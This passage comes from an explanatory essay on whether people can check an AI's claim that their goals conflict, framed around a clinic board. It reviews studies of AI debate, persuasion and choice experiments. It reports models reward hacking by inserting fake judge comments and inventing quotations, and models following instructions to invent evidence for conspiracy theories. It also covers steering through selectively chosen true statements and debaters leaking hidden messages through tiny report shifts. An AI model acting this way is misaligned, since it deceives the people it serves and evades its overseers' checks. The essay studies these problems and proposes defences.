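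A single criticism did nearly as well as a full debate with rebuttals. If that holds for people, the clinic's board could skip the rebuttals and ask a second AI for one tool or one faulty step.

### Training with debate

Developers can also use debates to train AIs. A common method rewards a model when another AI judges its answer to be right, but the model may learn to fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained them.

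The researchers then trained the same model to act as the critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the rewards came from an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which is more important because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

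The critic soon found weaknesses in the judge too. Before the researchers limited the length of its criticisms, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. With criticisms of at most 150 words, the game stayed balanced, though a subtle error may take more words to explain. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic ended up quibbling over ambiguous wording because its reward depended on winning. It also invented quotations when it faced a weakened judge.

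A board should therefore expect an opponent trained in this way to attack a sound claim as readily as a false one. This matters less if the opponent has to produce a tool, because anyone can expose an invented tool by counting the patients. An accusation that a step is faulty takes more care to check, and the proponent should have a chance to answer it. Kenton and colleagues found that one extra turn for a reply helped when the judge was weak.

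They warn that training on value judgements may go differently, because persuasive or flattering arguments are harder to tell from sound ones when there is no right answer.

### Questions without a right answer

The questions in all of these experiments had right answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in front of an AI judge. They first asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions the models answered consistently.

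Before some of the debates, the models read a description of a judge who probably disagreed with them, then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's presumed side, but rarely switched when they read no such description. An AI that argues before a clinic's board could likewise defend the answer the board hopes to hear, that its wishes are compatible.

The models won more often when they defended their own views, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder. However, another AI rated their arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant. When the debaters took turns, the judge tended to favour whichever spoke second. The judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of debates, regardless of who defended it. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior opinions played a large part, but some positions may also be easier to defend.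 The questions had no right answers, so nobody can say whether the debates improved its judgement.

This is a reason for the clinic to debate only whether a tool can meet all three fairness wishes, not which of them to give up. Even on that question, the experiments have an important limitation: none of the judges had a stake in the result. Board members who spent months on their list would be relieved to hear that their wishes are compatible, so they may judge the opponent's arguments too leniently. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, and suggested using several judges and training them. Nobody seems to have tested debate on people whose own wishes were in dispute.

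The clinic's policy on patients who refuse treatment is harder. The opponent could propose a policy that seems to satisfy both principles, such as explaining the risks repeatedly until the patient agrees. The board could check its records for patients who still refused after a second explanation. But if the debate turns to whether those patients came to harm, the board should decide what it means by harm instead of declaring either AI the winner.

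## Whether people can tell a demonstration from persuasion

A board that accepts the AI's claim may have checked it, or the AI may have persuaded the members without their checking it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But people can accept reasons without inspecting them, even when they could have done so.

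To find out whether people are checking, researchers must have an AI defend both true and false claims and compare how often people accept each kind. Suppose 100 boards hear a true claim that their wishes conflict and 100 others hear a false one. The table gives invented results for three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Boards that accept the true claim | Boards that accept the false claim | Difference |
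|---|---|---|---|
| A bare statement | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| A fluent essay | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| A proof with figures to count | 85 | 15 | 70 |

Whether the claim is true or false, 30 more boards accept it after reading the essay than after reading the bare statement. If the researchers had tested only true claims, they would have ranked the essay first, above the proof. But the essay doesn't help anyone tell a real conflict from an imaginary one. Only the difference between the acceptance rates for true and false claims is evidence that people are checking.

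The difference also determines how far other people can rely on a board's approval. If half of the AI's claims are true, 53% of the claims that boards accept after reading the essay are true (90 out of 170), compared with 85% of those they accept after the proof.

If the false claims in the test contain clumsy mistakes, people will spot them easily and seem better at verifying claims than they are. The AI should therefore defend a false claim as skilfully as a true one, and the two claims should be as alike as possible.

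### When the better argument wins

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied when one person can show an answer to others. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who worked on groups solving mathematical problems, called an answer demonstrable when four conditions hold:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, that determines which answers are right.
2. The group has enough information to find the answer within that system.
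3. The members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a right solution when they see one.
4. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

The conflict between the clinic's three fairness wishes can meet all four conditions. Everyone on the board accepts counting, the premises are on the list, and the proof needs only multiplication and division. The dispute about patients who refuse treatment fails the first condition because the board members don't agree on what harm is. The third condition depends on the audience, so the same proof may be a demonstration to the clinic's accountant but only a show of confidence to a colleague who has forgotten how percentages work.

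People can be very good at telling a demonstration from persuasion when the conditions hold. In a well-known puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say they can't tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

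In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier published experiments with problems of this kind. They gave each participant an argument against their chosen answer. Many of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who was right switched. The arguments contained no signs of confidence, and people who had been sure of a wrong answer were as likely to switch as people who had doubted it. In group discussions, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even if someone else was more confident.

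Many of the participants then solved new problems of the same kind on their own. This is good evidence that they had understood the argument, since people who had merely deferred would have learned nothing they could apply to the new problems.

Nicolas Claidière, Trouche and Mercier followed this up in 2017 with larger groups. The right answer to a puzzle that most people get wrong spread through a group when its members could talk, but little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. In further experiments, the argument survived being passed from person to person, while the authority of the person giving the answer made little difference.

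These experiments come close to the test with true and false claims, and people passed it. But the arguments for wrong answers were the kind that ordinary people give, not the best that a capable AI could write. The problems were also short enough to keep in mind all at once. The clinic's board can still use the last step. After the explanation, someone could give the members a new list of wishes, for a clinic where illness is equally common in both groups, and ask whether they conflict. A member who says yes has learned the AI's conclusion but not the reason for it.

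### When false claims persuade as well as true ones

The results are much worse when people can't check the evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A fact-checking program classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

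The table shows how many points people moved, on average, towards the side the AI argued for. The AI had permission to lie in every row except the third.

| AI | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
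| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The difference between the columns is not significant in the first two rows and has no consistent direction in the last three. So arguing for the truth gave the AI no reliable advantage. With the first model, participants even rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and trusted AI more afterwards.

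Arguing for the truth did produce more large changes in belief. When that model argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The false beliefs were also easy to undo. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start. But a board that hears a false claim from its AI may never get a correction.

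Telling the AI to use only accurate claims made its arguments for a theory about two thirds less effective, while its arguments against one worked nearly as well as before. This was partly because the AI didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Even without the accuracy instruction, another model, GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of such conversations, and belief in it fell by 14 points on average.

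In these cases, the AI provided the protection, not the listener. Costello and colleagues point out that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so an invented fact persuades them as well as a real one. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the participants did not know enough to recognise a right answer. The clinic's board would be in the same position if the AI's argument depended on figures from medical journals that nobody on the board had read.

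People were more careful about what they would repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of those increases was clearly different from chance. It may therefore help to ask one board member to explain the conflict to the others in her own words and under her own name. Nobody has tested this, and reluctance to post about conspiracies may come more from embarrassment than from doubt.

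### Why AIs are persuasive

The largest comparison of AIs with skilled human persuaders covers 18,978 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. The AIs still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

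The AIs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against the AI that beat them. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

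Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely tracked the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

These were policy questions, so the experiment can't show whether people accept true conclusions more often than false ones. The link with the number of claims is also only a correlation, although the experiment that slowed the AI down supports it. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of long explanations, because an AI can produce thirty supporting points for a false conflict as easily as for a real one, and the number of points can persuade a board that hasn't checked any of them. The board could ask for the shortest argument that would establish the conflict,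 and check it before reading the rest.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift that the AIs had caused had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, a clinic may already have acted on the shift and bought its scanner.

People also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against whatever view the participant held. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more.

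According to Tomaino, people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as fixed or its opinions as not genuine. A board will presumably argue harder over a large purchase than over exercise. The AI could also make arguing easier by stating what would prove it wrong, such as one possible tool that meets all three fairness wishes. The members could then look for such a tool even if they think an AI can't change its mind.

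### Why elections may be the wrong comparison

So far, AIs have had little visible influence on people's views outside experiments, which is surprising if they are so persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

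Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Election results are weak evidence about AI persuasion, since many other things affect how people vote, and advertisements differ from conversations. But foreign propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT did no better, and some had to write the replies to their own posts.

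*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, also concludes that AIs probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab, though it warns that AIs' abilities are hard to measure.

Attention seems to explain this. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments have agreed to sit through a long conversation and tend to treat the AI as a trusted source, while voters ignore most of what reaches them. This is reassuring about elections, but offers little reassurance about the clinic. Its board is much more like the people in the experiments than like a voter who gets an unwanted text message, because it asked for the AI's opinion, will read the whole answer, and consulted the AI for knowledge its members lack.

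### When checking turns into deferring

In most of the persuasion experiments, people couldn't look anything up. Several studies seem to show that people fare better when they can do their own research, but a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone even if the person verifies nothing.

Suppose a woman answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. She knows 40 of the answers and would have to guess the other 60, so alone she gets about 70 right. An AI gets 75% right in both groups. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the AI on the rest, she gets 40 + 45 = 85 right, more than either would alone. Yet on the 60 questions where she needed help, she accepted all of the AI's answers, right and wrong, so the difference between her acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is zero.

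In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) think something like this happened in an influential 2022 experiment, in which people who talked with a language model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. In their reanalysis, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on the factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best on questions where they sent no messages. We would expect this if they answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

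Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern isn't proof. The pattern was absent in the other half of the experiment, where people answered questions about a long story they had no time to read and so couldn't have known the answers beforehand. The trick can't explain the gains there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers. The participants answered two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They saw the answer given by GPT-4, a model from 2023, and knew it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

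The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants without the list answered 74% correctly and those with it 73%, so despite their research, neither group did better than it would have by copying the model.

However, overall accuracy can obscure how well people verify answers. Someone who accepted 90% of the model's right answers and 76% of its wrong ones would also score about 73%, so the researchers looked at right and wrong answers separately. After participants did their own research, they were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

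Their written comments suggest why. Several had looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted this in its favour. One explained that no information had "specifically disputed the answer". That inference is reasonable only for someone who would probably have found a contradiction if there was one, so it is a poor one for a layperson with 20 minutes and a question about surgery. The guiding questions didn't help much because, when the model was wrong, experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

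The clinic's board would make the same mistake if its members spent an evening trying and failing to invent a tool that meets all three wishes, then concluded that the AI must be right. A current model would be wrong less often than GPT-4 and might write better guiding questions, but its remaining mistakes would be harder for a layperson to find.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. A list of research questions gives people more work without making any check easier. This also fits an experiment that Chenglei Si and colleagues published in 2023, in which 80 people judged factual claims using either Wikipedia passages or ChatGPT's explanations. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

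Si and colleagues then showed people two explanations by the AI, one for each side. This reduced the over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than those who had only the passages. Giving people an explanation along with the passages didn't help either. When the AI was wrong, Jain and colleagues' participants also did worse if they saw its verdict than if they saw only its evidence. It therefore seems wise for the clinic's AI to give the members the patient counts and let them work out the false-alarm rates before it tells them its conclusion.

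### Steering with true statements

Comparing acceptance of true and false claims can't detect every kind of influence. If the AI's claim is true and the board accepts it after a proper check, the board passes the test, but the AI may still have influenced what the board does next.

Suppose the board again adds its fifth wish, to find at least half of the ill in each group. Wishes 1, 2 and 3 then conflict, and so do wishes 1, 3 and 5. The board has to give up either wish 1, wish 3, or both wishes 2 and 5.

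An AI that wanted the board to abandon wish 1 could write that this wish is part of both conflicts and that giving it up would end them. Both statements are true, and a proof checker would accept them, but they are equally true of wish 3, which the AI doesn't mention.

The order in which the AI shows conflicts can also sway people's choices. Suppose the AI wants the board to keep wishes 1 and 3. It first shows only the conflict among wishes 1, 2 and 3 and suggests dropping wish 2, so the board drops it. A week later the AI reports the second conflict. The board has already settled on a list built around wishes 1 and 3, so it drops wish 5 as well. If the members had seen both conflicts on the first day, they might have given up wish 3 and kept the other four.

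Costello and colleagues saw something similar when they told GPT-4o to be accurate. Of the claims it made in favour of conspiracy theories, 5.9% were plainly false, compared with 22.8% for the same model without the instruction. Yet in the conversations where it still argued for the theory, it kept 64% of its effect. It could mislead people with true claims, which psychologists call paltering, by picking suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting two claims side by side so that they seemed connected.

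*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as one in which every piece of evidence is true, but together the pieces make the reader believe a false explanation more strongly than the real one. A follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a terrorist attack in Paris. Some posts placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began, and later ones reported his death. A reader can easily conclude that he was the first victim, although no post gives the order of the deaths.

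In both papers the readers were AI models, not people. Most of the models usually accepted such conclusions. A majority vote among five copies of a model didn't solve the problem, presumably because each copy filled the gap in the same way.

The follow-up also tests a safeguard, a program that warns readers when no single post directly supports the conclusion and they would have to assume a connection. With these warnings, four models' accuracy in judging claims rose by between 5.6 and 29.0 percentage points. The clinic's AI could do something similar by attaching to each conclusion the line that establishes it. This would expose a conclusion that only sounds as if it follows. It wouldn't expose the trick with wish 1, because that trick depends on what the AI left out, and the proof supports everything the AI did tell the board.

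### Honest debaters with a second aim

Debate doesn't remove this freedom either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly, because it can choose which true claims to present, how to phrase them and when to bring them up. In their example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance is to blame. It can win by picking accurate evidence that also points to the maintenance crew.

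In a mathematical model of debate, a debater reports at each step the probability that a calculation will go one way, and a rival can challenge any report that is too far off. The debater can convey one of two opposite messages by adding a tiny amount to every report or subtracting it. If this shift stays within the allowed error, the debater wins about as often as it would without the shift.

The leaked information grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the whole message has leaked. A shift of one percentage point is invisible in any single report, but over 10,000 steps it is about as noticeable as a shift of ten points over 100 steps.

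Holland and colleagues propose letting the rival also challenge the average of many recent reports. Honest errors tend to cancel out in an average but a steady shift doesn't, so an average over 100 steps can reveal a shift ten times smaller than a check on a single step can. With this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one that shifts its reports by more than the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and shifts below the limit remain possible.

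The theorems are about how much the record of a debate reveals, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The work had no human participants. The safeguard also depends on comparing each report with a correct value, but there is none for which of two conflicts the AI should show first.

### What the clinic can do about selection

With two conflicts and three repairs, the simplest protection is for the AI to show all three repairs in one table, in random order, with the wishes that the board would keep and lose under each. The members could then more easily catch an AI that left out a repair, because they can work out the full list from the two conflicts.

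This isn't practical with hundreds of conflicts, since somebody has to choose which ones the board sees. The board could set a rule before it knows the results, such as showing the shortest conflicts first, and have a second AI confirm that the first one followed it. No rule is neutral, and this one would delay the long conflicts, which may involve the wishes members care about most. But setting the rule in advance at least keeps the AI from choosing one that suits its own aims.

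A second AI can also look for omissions. The board could ask it which true fact missing from the first AI's account would be most likely to change the board's decision. In the example above, the answer would be that giving up wish 3 also ends both conflicts. An ordinary debate, in which the opponent tries to show that something is false, is no use against an AI that has told only the truth.

The board can measure the influence of order by giving half of its members the repairs in one order and half in the reverse, and having everyone write down their choice before they talk. If most people pick whichever repair came first, the order has partly determined the decision. A board of six is too small for a reliable result, but a hospital group with many boards could learn something from this test.

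### Developers' rules on manipulation

Anthropic and OpenAI both address this kind of steering in their published rules for their models. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should never try to create a false impression, whether through lies, technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading framing. Claude may change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. According to the constitution, Claude is probably manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing or that they would be upset to discover.

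OpenAI's Model Spec similarly forbids a model from steering users to serve its own agenda. Its examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

An AI that followed either document wouldn't hide the alternative to giving up wish 1. But neither document settles what an AI without an agenda should show first, and it has to show something first. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it doesn't mislead. So Claude might begin with the repair it thinks will upset the board least, which may be kind but still favours one outcome.

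Published rules are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. When Costello and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it did so in 97% of the conversations, and 41% of its claims supporting the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied 21% of the time. The experiment tested whether models obey an instruction to mislead, not whether they steer people without being told to. Deliberate selection of true statements would be harder to catch than these lies, because a fact-checker would find nothing false. The board can ask the AI why it chose a particular order, but must take the answer on trust unless someone can test it.

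### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who are told that their own wishes conflict can judge if the claim is true. The experiments on persuasion used conspiracy theories, government policies and matters of taste, and those on checking used puzzles and questions of fact. Participants in Eifler and Fouilhé's studies learned about conflicts between goals, but the researchers had assigned the goals, and no program was designed to mislead participants about which ones conflicted.

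Results may well differ when the claims are about people's own wishes. Members who are attached to their list may reject true and false claims alike, or they may defer more than usual because hearing of a conflict has shaken their confidence. Either reaction would move the acceptance rates for true and false claims in the same direction. If researchers tested only false claims, a board that rejected them out of stubbornness would look careful, because its stubbornness would show only when it rejected true ones.

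The clinic's case would make a good experiment. Researchers would recruit people who run clinics, have them write and confirm their own fairness wishes, and keep those who asked for all three. Half of these participants would receive patient records in which illness is more common in one group, so that their wishes conflict if every tool makes both kinds of error. The other half would receive records in which illness is equally common across groups, so that a tool could meet all three wishes. An AI would tell everyone that no tool can meet all three, so for the second half it would have to hide a false step in its proof. Some participants would get an essay, some a table of patients to count, and some an opponent who may attack the proof.

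The researchers could present the possible repairs in random order to participants whose wishes really conflict, and see whether the order changes what those participants give up. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the other participants that their wishes had been compatible.

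## What people do when shown an inconsistency of their own

Economists have run experiments that come close to the missing one. People choose between bets, and the researchers then show them that their choices break a general rule for consistent choosing (an "axiom of choice behaviour") and let them revise. How people respond depends a lot on the rule and on how the researchers ask. The experiments can't show whether people would catch a false claim of inconsistency, because the choices really did break the rules.

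### Four rules of choice

Most of the experiments use some of these rules:

- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. The board member whose preferences among three scanners formed a cycle broke this rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks an option from three should still pick it after one of the other two disappears. The member who switched to the mid-priced scanner when a very expensive one joined the list broke this rule.
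- Stochastic dominance: if one bet gives at least as good a chance as another of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount, a person should choose it.
- Independence: someone who prefers bet p to bet q should still prefer p when there is some fixed chance of getting a third bet, r, instead of whichever one they chose.

People can break stochastic dominance without noticing. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used this pair of bets, in which a random draw decides which column pays out.

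| Chance of the column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Bet 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both bets give a 20% chance of €30. Bet 1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for bet 2, so the rule favours bet 1. But if the last column comes up, someone who took bet 1 gets nothing and learns that bet 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take bet 2. When other researchers offered 90 people the same bets with smaller prizes, 42% took bet 2.

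### The Allais choices

The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In his example, a lottery has 100 tickets, and a person chooses first between A and B, then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
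| D | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it is a sure million, and then D, because a 10% chance of 5 million looks better than an 11% chance of 1 million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cover that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so under the independence axiom a person who picks A should also pick C.

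The conflict also follows from a little algebra. Let u(5), u(1) and u(0) be the value that a person puts on winning 5 million, 1 million and nothing. In expected utility theory, the standard theory built on these rules, people choose the bet with the highest average value. Preferring A to B then means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

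Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

This is the reverse of the earlier result, so no values for the three prizes fit both choices.

Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, made the equivalent of choices A and D when Allais put such a problem to him in 1952. After thinking it over, he reversed the second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who gives up a sure million for B and draws ticket 1 loses that million, while someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing D never had much chance of winning. Both men accepted that the choices break independence, but they disagreed about whether to give up the choices or the rule.

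### Reading the arguments and choosing again

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, describe early attempts to find out which side other people would take. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices and read arguments for and against five rules. He then discussed the rules with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most choices fitted the rules from the start or after the discussion. However, he may have steered them without meaning to, since he could say what he liked.

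In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of a conversation. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money, showed each person an argument for the opposite choice, and asked them to choose again. Most people who had violated the independence axiom kept their choices. In a second experiment, participants read an argument for each side before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most of them followed the axiom in Allais's problem.

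Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment with 147 people, who could win real money, and published the results in 2024. Sixty people broke independence before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many people had switched in each direction. The 60 who had broken the rule read the case for it, and 32 of them changed their choices to follow it. The 87 who had followed the rule read Allais's case against it, and 31 of them switched to Allais's pattern.

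The arguments therefore changed many minds, but in both directions. If the researchers had shown only the argument for independence, they would have seen just over half of the people who broke the rule accept it, and might have concluded that these people had finally understood. An AI that explains only one side of a conflict could easily make the same mistake.

Before the arguments, people broke the rule about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. Afterwards, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and 11 in the opposite direction. People seem readier to correct an inconsistency when they can't think of a good reason for it.

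### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided arguments by asking people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for bets. For each rule, they decided whether to let it settle a later choice or to make that choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so accepting a bad rule could cost them money.

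The researchers used the four rules above and two others. Consistency requires people to make the same choice when they face the same pair again. Branch independence requires them not to reverse their choice between two bets when the part the bets have in common changes. The list also contained a reversed version of each rule, to catch people who would accept anything. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. On average, about 85% of participants accepted an ordinary rule, and about 10% accepted a reversed one.

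Participants then made 33 choices between bets. The researchers had picked many of these choices because people often break the rules on them. Participants broke a rule 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not, which is not a significant difference. So people who sincerely want to follow a rule may still be unable to tell when they are breaking it, as the clinic's board could not see the conflict in its own list.

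Finally, the researchers showed each participant every case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted. Participants could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
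| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people both dropped the rule and changed a choice, or changed a choice in a way that still broke the rule. When people resolved a conflict with an ordinary rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choice. When the rule was reversed, they more often dropped it. This suggests that people were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen, and it is the closest these experiments come to comparing true claims with false ones.

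But Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only independence, weakens that conclusion. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases, and to fit its reversed version just as often. They also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% and 17%), while people with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). Some of those who changed their choices to fit independence may have been deferring to the rule rather than agreeing with it.

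### Mistakes or considered preferences

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data from the 110 original participants, giving each person more equal weight. People changed their choices reliably more often for an ordinary rule than for its reversed version in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other rules, the data could hardly have shown a difference. For example, only 5% of participants had accepted reversed consistency, which left little to compare.

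Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had broken the rule changed 21% of the offending choices, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. In the original experiment, the averages were 71% and 17%. The effect is therefore real, but the new participants left most of their violations unchanged.

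In the new experiment, 51% of people also accepted the reversed rule, which would give them an option they had just turned down. Few can have wanted that, and many were probably not paying attention or had misunderstood the picture. A click on "accept" is therefore weak evidence that someone holds a principle. A board member's confirmation of the AI's version of a wish is also weak evidence if the member gives it without judging a case.

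Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They tested four rules (stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence) on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the reversed rules, called each rule a "choice assistant", and let everyone revise, including people who had not accepted the rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person accepted the rule in the end and followed it, and as intentional if the person did not accept the rule in the end and still broke it.

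About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one of these groups, and about 70% of those were intentional. Among people who had accepted the rule at the start, the only people Nielsen and Rehbeck looked at, the intentional share was about 30 percentage points lower for each rule. For transitivity, it was 43% instead of 73%.

Both ways of counting introduce bias. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the people most likely to reject a rule. Herweg and colleagues included them, but in about 70% of the cases they classed as intentional, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed that answer. Someone may decline a rule because they like to choose for themselves, or because they expect to follow it anyway. If they then click through the last screen without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues' method counts this as a deliberate violation.

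### Two descriptions side by side

Benjamin and colleagues found a way to show people an inconsistency without naming a rule or making an argument. They had 596 students at Cornell University choose between imaginary retirement investments, each described in several ways. For example, one screen described an investment as having a 50% chance of paying $150,000 a year and a 50% chance of leading to a second draw, which was equally likely to pay $108,000 or $52,000. Another screen described the same investment as a 50% chance of $150,000, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000.

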